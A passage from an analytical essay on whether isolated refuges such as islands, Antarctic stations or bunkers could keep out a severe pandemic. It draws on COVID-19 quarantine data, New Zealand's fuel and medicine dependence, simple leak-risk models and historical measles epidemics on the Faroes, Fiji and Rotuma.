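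In the same model, a virus with a shorter incubation period was less likely to leak from quarantine, because tests and symptoms revealed infections sooner. The worst case for a refuge would be a pathogen that spreads easily and goes undetected for a long time.

### Antarctic stations and ships

Antarctica has the most remote communities on Earth. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* reports that at least 1,000 people at 38 stations there stayed free of COVID-19 through the southern winter of 2020. Visiting crews had no direct contact with station staff, who left cargo untouched for 72 hours and then disinfected it. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* describes how national programmes also cut their work to a minimum, and quarantined and tested people before they travelled.

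Antarctica's first COVID-19 outbreak came in December 2020, among soldiers and maintenance workers at Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins station. Liggett, Frame and colleagues (2024) report 58 cases there and describe later outbreaks at other stations in *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism*. A year later, 16 of 25 vaccinated researchers tested positive seven days into their expedition to Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station. At France's Dumont d'Urville station, 20 of 21 staff tested positive in November 2022. That month the virus had also infected about a tenth of the people at the American McMurdo station, the largest on the continent.

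These later outbreaks are poor evidence about strict isolation, because once vaccines were available the national programmes stopped trying to keep the virus out and accepted some cases. But the outbreaks do show how far an infection can spread inside a small community, though none of the programmes has reported a death. People at these stations eat and sleep close together, which makes it almost impossible to separate the sick, and there is no intensive care. A refuge with 100 or 150 residents would have much the same difficulty.

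Infection can also come aboard a ship before it leaves port. The cruise ship *Greg Mortimer* sailed for Antarctica in March 2020, almost certainly with someone already infected on board. Eventually 59 per cent of its 217 passengers and crew tested positive for COVID-19, and one crew member died. Later that year, a Chilean navy support ship in Antarctic waters had only three known cases in a crew of 208.

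### Infection that was already inside

*An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base* (Allen, Bradburne and colleagues, 1973) describes a small British base on Adelaide Island that lost all physical contact with the outside world on 18 March 1969, when the last aircraft left. Nobody had a cold for the next 17 weeks. On 14 July one man developed one, and over the following two weeks the illness spread from person to person. Six of the 12 men at the base developed clear colds.

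Allen and colleagues could not identify a virus. They tried to grow one from nasal samples, looked for new antibodies in the men's blood and put samples from the men into the noses of ten volunteers, of whom only one developed even a doubtful cold. The samples may have deteriorated on the voyage home. At midwinter the men had opened new boxes and put on suits with used handkerchiefs in the pockets, but these seemed an unlikely source because the first cold came three weeks later. Dogs, the only animals at the base, also seemed unlikely because no known human respiratory virus came from them. The remaining explanation was that one of the men had carried a virus in his airways for months without symptoms, and that something, perhaps a sudden drop in temperature four days before the first cold, had reactivated it.

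A later study makes that explanation more plausible. *Persistent parainfluenza virus shedding during isolation at the South Pole* (1981) describes the winter of 1978 at the American station there, which was cut off for eight and a half months. Illness broke out after 10 weeks and again after 29. This time researchers found a cause, parainfluenza viruses, which usually cause colds. They recovered the viruses from both sick and healthy people throughout the winter, long after anyone would normally have stopped carrying them.

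This is a problem for Jebari's proposal to quarantine new crew members for a few weeks before they enter a refuge. Quarantine works by waiting until an infection becomes apparent or ends, and some people at the South Pole were still shedding virus after months. Both cases involved mild illnesses, and neither shows that a deadly pathogen could persist in the same way. But a planner could not rule this out for a new pathogen without months of data on how long people carry it.

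### Birds

Infection can also reach isolated places without human visitors. H5N1 bird flu has killed millions of birds and other animals since 2020. By 2026, mainland Australia was the only continent where nobody had found the current strain. On 14 June, it was found in a migratory bird in the south of Western Australia. By the end of the month there were five cases, all in migratory seabirds, according to Xinhua's *Australia reports 5th mainland case of H5N1 bird flu* (2026).

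New Zealand followed on 15 July, when officials confirmed the virus in a brown skua found on a Wellington beach. Xinhua's *New Zealand confirms 1st case of highly infectious bird flu in seabird* (2026) adds that the government had begun vaccinating 300 breeding birds from its most endangered species. The first case in a native bird was confirmed two days later, according to CNA's *New Zealand confirms first H5N1 bird flu case in native bird* (2026). An expert later concluded that the second case found had come first, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Second discovered bird flu case came first, expert confirms* (2026), so the virus had been in the country for some time before anyone knew.

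The third case was a northern giant petrel, a large seabird that breeds on New Zealand's subantarctic islands. A ranger found it dead near the southern tip of the North Island in August. In News Wire's *Bird flu confirmed in a giant petrel found dead on a remote Wairarapa beach* (2026), the country's chief veterinary officer said that such birds can reach the coast in poor weather and that more cases were likely. By then New Zealand had found no infected poultry and no mass deaths of wild birds.

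Distance kept H5N1 bird flu out of Australia and New Zealand for about six years. Strict border controls on people could not have delayed it much longer, because wild birds carry the virus. H5N1 rarely infects humans, and usually only after long, close contact with many sick birds, so its arrival on remote islands was not a danger to most islanders. But if a pathogen spread easily among seabirds and from them to people, remote islands would lose much of their advantage, and those with large seabird colonies might be among the worst places to hide.

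### How many arrivals a small island can handle

The more people enter a refuge, the greater the chance that one of them brings in an infection. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* (Nishiura, Wilson and Baker, 2009) calculates how long an island should quarantine travellers if it keeps its airport open briefly during an influenza pandemic. In its scenario, 20 aircraft bring 8,000 people before the border closes completely. The paper cautiously assumes that every infected traveller caught the virus at the moment of arrival.

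An infected traveller escapes notice if they never show symptoms during quarantine, and is dangerous on release only if still infectious. The share of infected travellers who meet both conditions after *t* days is

risk(*t*) = (1 − G(*t*)) × (1 − αF(*t*))

Here G(*t*) is the share who are no longer infectious by day *t*, F(*t*) is the share of eventual symptomatic cases who have fallen ill by then, and α is the proportion who ever develop symptoms, which they assumed to be two thirds. After 8.6 days, about 3 per cent would still be infectious, and nearly everyone who was going to fall ill would have done so. Only the third without symptoms would go unnoticed. A third of 3 per cent is 1 per cent, so quarantine would stop 99 per cent of infectious people from entering the community. With a rapid test that detected 69 per cent of infections, 5.7 days would achieve the same result. Nishiura and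 colleagues recommended nine days without testing or six days with it.

More arrivals would not change that percentage, but they would increase the number of infectious people released. A quarantine of 8.7 days would typically release one infectious person if 1 per cent of the 8,000 travellers were infected, and eight if 10 per cent were. Because these people would be near the end of their infections, the simulations usually produced no further cases on the island. With many more travellers, some onward spread would be likely.

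The calculation leaves out most of the routes that caused leaks in 2020 and 2021. Nishiura and colleagues assumed that no one would catch influenza inside the facility, that security would be perfect and that staff would spot every traveller with symptoms. At Grout and colleagues' rate of 6.1 failures per 1,000 infected travellers, 80 infected travellers would cause an average of about 0.5 leaks, and 800 would cause about five. These figures are approximate, because influenza and COVID-19 differ and a nine-day stay exposes staff less than a 14-day one. Still, they suggest that at high infection rates the building and its workers would matter more than the length of the stay.

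Cutting traffic reduces all these risks except those brought by animals. Grout and colleagues call it the most direct way to reduce leaks, and their top priorities include capping or suspending travel from countries with many infections. Much of the protection Australia gained from its quarantine came from letting in few people. It received about 6,000 international arrivals a week during the period that Zachreson and colleagues modelled, compared with over 1.5 million a month before the pandemic. At five leaks per 100,000 travellers, the lower volume would produce about one leak a month and the higher volume over 75.

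## Can an isolated place do without trade?

A refuge that keeps out every infected traveller can still fail if it lacks food, fuel, medicines, machine parts or someone who can make repairs. Whether an infection gets in is partly a matter of luck, and a well-run border may keep it out for years. Shortages are much more predictable, because once deliveries stop, the size of the stocks and the rate of use determine roughly when they will run out.

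The places that can most easily close their borders are often poorly equipped to do without imports. An island is easy to guard because nearly everything arrives through a few ports and airports, but a small, remote population cannot support factories for most of what it uses. Boyd and Wilson describe this as a paradox for New Zealand in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025). Its geography and resources give it a fairly good chance of surviving a global catastrophe, but its greatest vulnerability is the collapse of trade that would follow almost any such catastrophe. Their updated ranking of islands, *Optimizing Island Refuges against Global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), had already noted persisting weaknesses in even the best candidates. In 2022 they conceded that work on island refuges, including their own, may not have put enough emphasis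 on trade.

### Food and farm diesel

New Zealand's food exports alone contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat, according to Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*. But the country's farms burned about 295 million litres of diesel in 2019, and they also depend on imported machinery, fertiliser and seeds.

Boyd and colleagues estimated the minimum diesel needed to feed the whole population if farms concentrated on a single food. They calculated how much land would supply enough energy and protein, multiplied it by the diesel that farms use per hectare, and added fuel for trucks making a 20-kilometre round trip to a processing plant. Milk would take 38.7 million litres a year and potatoes 12.3 million. Wheat would take only 5.4 million, about half a day of the country's normal diesel use, but would need 2.7 times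 the area that farmers now plant with it, or about a quarter of all land under grain.

These figures are minimums, because they assume normal harvests, which would be hard to get without fertiliser, and leave out delivery from the processing plants to people's homes. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, New Zealand could feed itself on a small fraction of the diesel it burns now. But other users might burn the diesel first. The national fuel plan gives priority to customers such as emergency services, health care and food distribution, but Boyd and colleagues note that it does not appear to include farm machinery.

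### How long the fuel would last

New Zealand has not refined its own fuel since its only refinery, at Marsden Point, closed in 2022. In 2023, 70 per cent of its fuel came from Singapore and South Korea, according to *Fuel Security Study* (Twomey, Heuser and colleagues, 2025), a report for the government. The refinery had mostly processed imported crude oil, so the country relied on tankers even before the closure.

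On 8 November 2026 the country held enough diesel for 25.7 days of normal use, according to *Fuel stock and shipping updates* (2026), from the business ministry, MBIE. A separate reserve of 87.5 million litres raised this to about 34 days. Ships on the way carried nearly as much again, but in a catastrophe some might never arrive.

Rationing would make these stocks last longer. Twomey and colleagues estimate that power, water, hospitals, emergency services and the armed forces use less than 5 per cent of normal diesel demand, and that food distribution and essential workers might add another 5 to 15 per cent. At 10 to 20 per cent of normal use, the November stocks would last between about six and eleven months. They would run out sooner in practice, since farms need diesel too and pumps cannot reach the fuel at the bottom of a tank. Diesel also keeps for only 6 to 24 months, so stricter rationing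 would eventually stop helping.

A collapse of trade would also shut down industries that need no imports. New Zealand's gas fields produce crude oil and condensate (a light oil) along with the gas, and the country exports these oils. Twomey and colleagues expect that the fields would close once the storage tanks filled with oil that nobody came to collect.

A milder version of this shock arrived in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East threatened shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20 per cent of the world's oil. According to Gray's *Middle East conflict*, around 80 per cent of that crude goes to Asian refineries, which supply New Zealand. MBIE's *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026) shows that the diesel held in the country fell from 25 days' cover on 1 March to 18.1 days three weeks later. MBIE had at first left out fuel on ships that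 were unloading, which made the position look worse than it was, and commentators predicted a severe diesel shortage by Easter. Six ships in port held another 11.6 days' worth, according to Newstalk ZB's *All eyes on diesel as Govt set to release latest fuel stocks*. By November, stocks of petrol, diesel and jet fuel were all larger than at the start of the crisis.

New Zealand probably came through because it could pay. Twomey and colleagues had argued that a small, wealthy country is less likely than others to run short of oil in a global oil crisis, because it can buy the little it needs. They had also argued that oil companies are good at finding new suppliers. Neither advantage would help if the refineries had no workers.

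The crisis also showed how slowly governments prepare for known risks. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd said that researchers had published on the vulnerability in 2023 and that the foreign ministry had modelled this exact scenario in July 2025. The government arranged the separate diesel reserve only after the crisis began, and its agreement with the fuel's owner runs until August 2027, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026).

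### Medicines, parts and skills

Wilson, Wood and Boyd (2025), in *Capacity to manufacture key pharmaceuticals in New Zealand after a global catastrophe*, looked up how manufacturers make the ten most widely prescribed medicines with acute uses, including paracetamol, the antibiotic amoxicillin and the asthma drug salbutamol. They concluded that New Zealand could probably make none of the ten by modern methods, mainly because it has no petrochemical refining apart from a methanol industry. For seven of the medicines, it also lacks catalysts or other ingredients.

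Older methods would fill a few of the gaps. Chemists could make aspirin from willow, at much greater cost, and slaughterhouses could again collect animal glands for hormones such as insulin, as New Zealand once did. Platinum and palladium for catalysts could come from car exhausts. This would take organisation and trained people, and Wilson, Wood and Boyd point out that industrial chemists and chemical engineers might be scarce if nobody could pay them or they had left the cities. Drug shortages would probably cause more deaths from infections, heart disease, stroke and asthma. These shortages would matter more for saving lives than for preserving humanity, which survived without these drugs until modern times.

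Machine parts are harder to assess because there are so many of them. *Supply chains to the last bus stop on the planet* (interest.co.nz, 2023) notes that New Zealand relies heavily on imported machinery and vehicles. The country scores less than 1 per cent of China's level on an index of manufacturing exports that Boyd and Wilson used in 2022. They worry about parts that nobody in the country can replace. One failure could damage the electricity or communications network, which would make other repairs harder and lead to more failures, until society settled at roughly the level of eighteenth-century farming.

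The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through with most of its technology intact. Boyd and Wilson give good reasons to doubt this, though they describe how a collapse could happen and do not show that it is likely. A country that rationed diesel to a fifth of normal use could strip its many idle trucks and tractors for parts, but it would have few large transformers, hospital scanners or other specialised machines to strip.

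### Why COVID-19 was a weak test

Several islands kept COVID-19 out for long periods, and closing the border seems to have done their economies little harm. In *The great divide*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) summarise their comparison of 193 jurisdictions and report no consistent relationship between strict border measures and economic growth in 2020 and 2021. This is evidence against the claim that governments have to choose between lives and the economy, but it does not show that an island can do without trade.

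The border measure in that study applied only to travellers, and ships carrying goods kept arriving. The study also compared places that were all part of the same world economy, with factories and refineries still working abroad, so at most it shows how much extra harm came from shutting out people. New Zealand's remoteness did bring delays and higher freight costs, and its government gave airlines substantial financial support, as interest.co.nz reports. But the country could still buy what it needed.

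Fuel use gives a better idea of what doing without trade would involve. During New Zealand's strictest lockdown, when people stayed at home and only essential businesses opened, the country still used 30 to 40 per cent of its normal diesel. At that rate, its November 2026 stocks would last about three to four months. By comparison, the typical jurisdiction in Oceania kept its borders at the highest level of restriction for 768 days, according to Boyd and colleagues.

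### Supply against exposure

A refuge that still has suppliers risks infection from ship crews whenever it accepts a shipment, but refusing shipments shortens the time it can hold out. New Zealand's normal demand for petrol, diesel and jet fuel is nearly 24 million litres a day. Most of its main terminals take tankers that carry 40 to 50 million litres, according to MBIE's *About our fuel system*, so a tanker has to arrive about every two days.

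Suppose that a refuge uses *c* million litres of diesel a day, starts with *S* million litres and wants to hold out for *T* days. If each tanker brings *q* million litres, the number of tankers it needs is

*n* = (*cT* − *S*) / *q*

If each tanker independently has a chance *p* of causing a leak, the chance that *n* tankers cause no leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this to New Zealand's diesel over two years, using the November stocks, tankers of 45 million litres and an invented leak risk of 1 in 100 per tanker.

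| Diesel use, compared with normal | Tankers needed | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 166 | 81 per cent |
| 35 per cent (strict lockdown) | 53 | 41 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 27 | 24 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 10 per cent |

The true risk per tanker could be far lower, and a refuge can stamp out some leaks, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the percentages. Cutting diesel use to a fifth reduces the number of tankers needed to about a sixth, because the starting stocks then cover a larger share of demand. Rationing therefore lowers the risk of a leak, however well or badly the quarantine works.

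Better handling of ships would lower the risk per tanker. Fuel is easy to unload without contact because it goes ashore through a pipe, and the crew can stay on board. The voyage can take up to about three weeks, longer than most quarantines, though an infection can last that long by passing from one sailor to the next. Some contact is harder to avoid, since a local pilot normally boards a large ship to guide it into harbour, and a badly ill sailor needs a hospital. Containers of medicines or spare parts need more handling, but port workers could leave them untouched for a few days first, as Antarctic stations did with cargo in 2020.

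Stockpiling avoids the dilemma for a while. Two years of diesel at a fifth of normal use would take about 1,560 million litres, more than four times what New Zealand held in November 2026. Because diesel spoils, the owners would have to keep selling old fuel and replacing it, which they could not do once tankers stopped arriving. Boyd and colleagues add that new tanks could lose their purpose as vehicles switch to electricity. Electric trucks would also be a kind of stockpile. New Zealand would have to import them, but it could use them for years, while a tanker's cargo is used up in days.

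Local fuel production has no such time limit. Boyd and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 hectares of canola, an oilseed crop, could supply enough biodiesel to grow wheat for everyone in New Zealand and to grow the canola itself. The country had only about 710 hectares of canola in 2020, but one existing plant can press roughly the necessary amount of oil. That plant makes cooking oil, and turning oil into biodiesel usually requires methanol. New Zealand makes its methanol from natural gas, and the gas fields might have closed by the time of the catastrophe. The country would have to solve problems like this beforehand, while it could still buy replacement equipment.

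Two refuges that were both free of the disease could also trade with each other at little risk. Wilson, Wood and Boyd suggest that New Zealand and Australia should plan to share the production of medicines, with New Zealand supplying biofuel for the cargo ships. Australia still refines some oil and makes some vaccines and generic drugs, but it imports 90 per cent of its medicines. In 2019 it also imported more than ten times as much refined oil as it exported, so it would have urgent shortages of its own. Wilson, Wood and Boyd acknowledge that New Zealand may have little to offer that Australia does not already produce.

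### Food and heat underground

A small closed refuge has no outside suppliers, so it must stock or make everything it needs. Baum and colleagues consider three sources of food. Stockpiles are simple but could take up much of the space. Growing plants would also freshen the air, though it could make the refuge more dependent on the surface. Making food chemically would use less energy than growing it, but the result might be unpleasant to eat.

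A rough calculation suggests that food stockpiles are less bulky than they sound. At the average New Zealander's energy intake, 100 people living on wheat alone would eat about 23 tonnes a year. Ten years' supply would fill a room ten metres square and three metres high, and would feed New Zealand for less than two hours. The residents would need other foods for vitamins, and ten years is a long time to keep grain edible, but storing food is far easier for a bunker than for a country because a bunker has so few people to feed.

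The choice of food also affects how hot the refuge gets. A person turns nearly all the energy in food into heat, about 100 watts on average, so 100 residents give off about 10 kilowatts. If they ate crops grown under lamps, and 1 per cent of the electricity became food energy (a round number for illustration), the lamps would draw about 1,000 kilowatts, nearly all of which would also become heat. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the rock around the refuge would gradually warm up and absorb less. A refuge that grew its food under lamps would therefore depend far more on the cooling pipes that Baum and colleagues propose.

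A refuge that relied on lamps and cooling pipes would need spare parts. With only 100 or 150 residents, it might also have nobody left who could repair a pump if one or two people died. A refuge that lived on stored food would have less equipment to maintain, but it would have to end its isolation or find another source of food before the stores ran out.

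## How long can isolation last, and what happens when it ends?

Even a well-stocked refuge faces some chance each month that the disease will get in and spread. These chances add up, so a border that works well for a year may be unlikely to hold for ten.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that leaks happen at an average rate of *h* per month. Suppose also that each leak has a probability *q* of containment, meaning that it dies out or officials stamp it out before it spreads through the refuge. Leaks that take hold then happen at an average rate of *h*(1 − *q*) per month. If that rate is constant and leaks are independent of one another, the chance that none takes hold in *T* months is

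P = exp(−*h*(1 − *q*)*T*)

Here exp(−*x*) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power −*x*. It gives the chance of seeing no events when the average number is *x*. That chance is 37 per cent when *x* is 1 and 5 per cent when *x* is 3.

The ten quarantine failures that Grout and colleagues counted in New Zealand happened between 17 June 2020 and 15 June 2021, which puts *h* at about 0.83 a month. The table shows the chance, at that rate, that no leak takes hold. The 21-month row runs from March 2020, when New Zealand closed its border, to the end of 2021, when most of its people had received a vaccine.

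| Length of isolation | No leaks contained | 90 per cent contained | 99 per cent contained | 99.9 per cent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.005 per cent | 37 per cent | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 21 months | Under 0.001 per cent | 17 per cent | 84 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 5 years | Under 0.001 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 61 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10 years | Under 0.001 per cent | 0.005 per cent | 37 per cent | 90 per cent |

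Containing 99 per cent of leaks instead of 90 per cent helps as much as cutting the number of leaks to a tenth. A refuge has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years only if uncontained leaks average no more than about one per 95 years.

New Zealand contained all ten of its leaks, but that does not show that its containment probability was close to 100 per cent. If the true probability were 74 per cent, the country would still contain ten out of ten about one time in 20, but its chance of getting through a year without a failure would be only about 7 per cent. In August 2021, 14 months after the count began, officials failed to stamp out an outbreak of the Delta variant. With 90 per cent containment, the average wait for such a failure would be 12 months.

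Neither assumption behind the formula is quite right. Delta made leaks both more likely and harder to contain, so the rate was not constant. When the rate varies, the exponent is the sum of each month's *h*(1 − *q*), and a few bad months can make up most of that sum. One month with five leaks, each with a one in five chance of taking hold, adds as much risk as a year at New Zealand's rate with 90 per cent containment.

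### What would change the leak rate

The leak rate is the number of infected people who arrive each month multiplied by the average number of leaks each one causes. New Zealand received about 80 infected arrivals a month, and each caused an average of about 0.0105 leaks. In a far deadlier pandemic the government would probably admit far fewer people, but a larger share of them might be infected. About 1 in 150 of New Zealand's travellers carried the virus. If 1 in 10 had, the same traffic would have caused nearly 13 leaks a month, and the country would have had to cut arrivals to about a fifteenth to keep its old leak rate.

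Quarantine rules have a large effect on how many infected travellers enter the community. Steyn, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*, simulated infected travellers passing through New Zealand's system. With a test before departure and another on arrival but no quarantine, about half of them entered the community. With five days of quarantine and one test, about a quarter were still infectious when released. With fourteen days and two tests, the share fell to about 2 per cent if each infected guest passed the virus to an average of 0.1 others, and to zero if guests did not infect one another. The last result assumes that nobody is infectious more than 14 days after catching the virus, which would not hold for every pathogen.

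In the same model, early detection improves containment. If border staff are tested every week, the first infected worker is also the first case detected in more than 80 per cent of the outbreaks that staff start, usually before more than three other people have caught the virus. If the first case detected is anyone else, the expected number is between 11 and 26, depending on how readily people with symptoms get tested. This happened in Auckland in August 2020, and the government immediately restricted travel, schools and businesses. A stretch of water inside a refuge can also act as a second barrier. When an outbreak on the North Island is first detected in a border worker, Steyn and colleagues estimate a chance of about 3 per cent that an infected person has already travelled to the South Island. If it is first detected in someone else, the chance is 8 to 15 per cent.

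A more infectious virus leaves less time for all this. At the infection rates Zachreson and colleagues assumed, one case of the original virus leads to nine new cases in the second round of infection, and one case of Delta leads to 36.

Fear of a deadlier disease would make border staff more careful. But it would also give people outside a stronger reason to hide symptoms or land without permission, and some staff might refuse to work. It is hard to guess whether the extra care would outweigh these problems.

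Strict quarantine began on Rotuma, a remote Polynesian island governed from Fiji, after measles devastated Fiji in 1875. *Extreme Mortality After First Introduction of Measles Virus to the Polynesian Island* (Shanks, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reports that all visitors had to come from or through Fiji, and that the official who governed the island was usually a doctor. Measles stayed out until January 1911, when a ship landed two sick women while the medical officer was away. One leak in about 35 years is a rate some 350 times lower than New Zealand's, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The rate was low because very few people visited, and the quarantine still depended on the medical officer being there.

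### What isolation is waiting for

If the leak rate stays above zero, the chance of keeping the disease out falls towards zero over time. Isolation therefore makes most sense as a way to wait for something, such as a vaccine or the pathogen dying out.

During COVID-19, isolated countries were waiting for a vaccine. New Zealand gave most of its doses, more than 10 million, between February 2021 and February 2022 (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon 2024, *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*). It bought them abroad. If a pandemic destroyed the countries that make vaccines, a refuge would need its own scientists and factories. Baum and Adams point out that China developed a COVID-19 vaccine and might do the same if it were a refuge from a worse pandemic. New Zealand would have a much harder time, since it probably couldn't make its own common medicines, and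 a bunker with 100 residents would have almost no chance.

The pathogen might also run out of people to infect. Before the vaccine, measles needed a population of roughly 300,000 to 500,000 to keep circulating, according to *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (Cant, Shanks and colleagues, 2024). In smaller populations it infected nearly everyone who could catch it and then died out. If a pandemic left only small, scattered groups outside the refuge, a similar virus would probably disappear. It could spread through one community within months but take years to reach all of them, as influenza did in the Pacific after 1918. A pathogen that also lived in animals, or in people who carried it for a long time, might never disappear, and COVID-19 has not.

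If everyone outside died, infected travellers would stop coming, so most of a refuge's risk from people would come in the early months. But the residents would still have to learn when it was safe to leave. Every scouting trip or new arrival could let the pathogen in, and a survivor who seemed healthy could still carry it.

### Why refuges reopened

The successful refuges of the COVID-19 pandemic reopened for reasons other than running out of supplies. New Zealand followed its elimination strategy for almost two years, according to the country's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC). By late 2021, Delta was spreading in Auckland and vaccine coverage was high, so continued isolation would have cost more and achieved less. Omicron became established in January 2022, and the government dropped most remaining controls that September.

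Public consent was weakening by then. A Royal Commission examined the later part of the response in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026). According to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026), the commission found that the response was effective, but that the move away from elimination was "far from smooth" and Auckland's lockdown at the end of 2021 lasted longer than necessary. It also criticised the government for failing to win public support.

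Cost was another complaint. In the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), the health minister quotes the commission's findings that ministers gave too little weight to jobs, businesses and everyday life. The minister also says that more than half of the country's COVID-19 fund of 60 billion New Zealand dollars (nearly 12,000 dollars per resident) went on things not directly related to the pandemic. The minister's government replaced the one under criticism, so the tone is partisan. The spending figure also weakens the case against isolation itself, because much of the money paid for other things.

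Other refuges ended their isolation in different ways. Most of Australia reopened in time for Christmas travel in 2021, and Western Australia followed once Omicron was already spreading there. China kept its controls longest, and Baum and Adams report that it even tested animals for the virus and destroyed infected ones. It abruptly dropped most of its controls in December 2022, after record case numbers and street protests against lockdowns in November.

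These examples probably understate how long people would accept isolation from something far deadlier. Much of the pressure to reopen came from people feeling that the danger had become tolerable, especially for the vaccinated. But a government would find it harder to promise an end date. According to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, the Royal Commission recommended presenting elimination as a temporary strategy, which is good advice when a vaccine is expected. If nobody knew whether a vaccine would ever come, the strategy could last for decades.

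### When a disease arrives late

A population that has avoided a disease for a long time has few immune people left. When the disease arrives, it can infect people of every age at once, including most of those who would otherwise look after the sick.

The best early record of what happens when isolation ends is *Observations Made During the Epidemic of Measles on the Faroe Islands*, by the Danish physician Panum. The islands had been free of measles for 65 years when a cabinetmaker arrived from Copenhagen on 28 March 1846. He had visited measles patients shortly before leaving and felt well throughout the eight-day voyage. Panum worked out that the rash appears about 14 days after infection, so the voyage was too short for the illness to show. Within about half a year, some 6,000 of the 7,782 islanders had caught measles. In one village of 100 people, Panum found 80 ill at the same time.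 Deaths among people in their fifties rose to about five times the usual level, while many of those over 65 escaped because they had caught measles in 1781. Panum thought the islands would probably have avoided the epidemic if the authorities had not lifted a quarantine rule some years earlier.

Measles killed at least 102 islanders, and Panum's upper estimate implies about 190. Even so, isolation may have saved more lives than the epidemic took. In a normal year, 1 in 65 islanders died, compared with 1 in 41 people in Denmark, and Panum thought the main reason for the lower death rate was that many diseases seldom reached the islands. In a population that size, the difference amounts to about 68 deaths a year. If isolation explained only a quarter of it, then in about 11 years isolation would have saved more lives than the epidemic took, even by the higher estimate.

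Measles did far more damage in the Pacific. In *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases*, Shanks describes how it reached Fiji in January 1875 on HMS *Dido*, which was bringing the senior chief, Cakobau, home from Sydney. One of his sons fell ill on the 19-day voyage, but Fiji had no quarantine procedure, and many people went aboard to welcome the party. The 69 high chiefs then met and carried the virus back to every part of the islands. Measles killed between a fifth and a quarter of the population, and all or nearly all of those chiefs. Shanks suggests that so many chiefs died because attendants crowded into their sickrooms and exposed the chiefs to more infections. Losing its leaders left Fiji less able to recover.

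On Rotuma, measles killed 334 of 2,616 people, or nearly 13 per cent. Shanks and colleagues note that this was almost ten times the death rate on the Faroes. Few people on either island group were immune, so lack of immunity cannot fully explain the difference. Researchers have proposed several other causes:

- People on Rotuma were genetically similar and had met few other microbes, which may have left them more vulnerable, according to Shanks and colleagues.
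- Measles weakens the immune system for a time, and three quarters of the measles deaths on Rotuma also involved illnesses of the gut. In the simulations by Cant and colleagues, measles alone had to kill about 14 per cent of those infected to match the record. It had to kill only about 3 per cent if other microbes could then attack weakened people. The records could not show whether those microbes arrived with measles or were already on the island.
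- The death rate may itself depend on how many people are already immune. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, showed that this could produce one huge epidemic followed by much smaller ones, without any genetic change. Adults often suffer more from a disease than children do, and people may become sicker when they are exposed to many infected people at once.

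The last explanation fits Rotuma's later measles epidemic, in 1927 and 1928, which killed only nine children under 16. Influenza arrived late and mild in American Samoa, but Penman and colleagues report that Niue, New Guinea and the Marshall Islands, which escaped the 1918 pandemic, had deadly influenza epidemics decades later from viruses that were not especially dangerous elsewhere. A short delay may let a virus weaken, but a long one may leave people more vulnerable to it.

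This would be a smaller problem for a refuge that closed today for a few years. Its adults would begin with much the same immunity as everyone else, and Penman and colleagues think that present-day Pacific islanders face no greater risk from new diseases than other people do. Nobody, inside or outside, would be immune to a new pathogen at the start. The danger would grow with time, as survivors outside became immune and children inside grew up without being exposed to common infections. When the two groups met again, the residents would be in a position similar to that of the Fijians in 1875.

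### Reopening with a vaccine

Vaccination can supply the immunity that isolation prevents people from gaining by infection. New Zealand had 2,276 fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 654 fewer in 2021, according to Plank and colleagues, partly because its controls also eliminated influenza. After it reopened, it had 2,735 more deaths than expected in 2022 and 1,235 more in 2023. The virus caused most of this rise, not the vaccine. Excess deaths were negative or near zero for most of the vaccine rollout.

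Using new census figures, an addendum under the same title (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) raised the estimate of excess mortality over the four years from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent. The total ranges from 316 deaths below expectation to 4,073 above it, depending on which pre-pandemic years are used to predict normal deaths. On any of these figures, New Zealand had much lower excess mortality than many comparable countries, where it was close to 10 per cent.

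Parliament of Australia's *Provisional mortality data and contributing factors to excess mortality* quotes the national statistics agency's view that some Australians who would normally have died in 2020 probably died in later years instead. These delayed deaths make the early mortality figures look better and the later ones worse, so the four-year total is the fairer measure.

China also reopened with vaccines, but less carefully. Many of its oldest people had not had a booster dose, and Omicron spread through most of the country within weeks. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Most outside estimates for the first two months range from 1 to 2 million deaths, or about 70 to 140 per 100,000 people. New Zealand's corrected excess mortality for 2022 and 2023 was within that range, at roughly 100 per 100,000. The clearest difference is that New Zealand's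 deaths were spread over two years, which gave hospitals more time to cope.

Even China's disorderly reopening was probably less deadly than facing the early strains without vaccines. Baum and Adams list estimated deaths by January 2022 of 461 per 100,000 in Russia and 432 in Mexico. Age and the quality of health care affect such comparisons. Omicron was also probably milder than Delta, so some of the benefit of waiting was luck.

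### Delay without a remedy

When a vaccine is coming, a refuge has to last only until its residents are vaccinated, and the deaths it prevents until then can be prevented permanently. New Zealand succeeded even though infections crossed its border almost every month, because it contained them for long enough.

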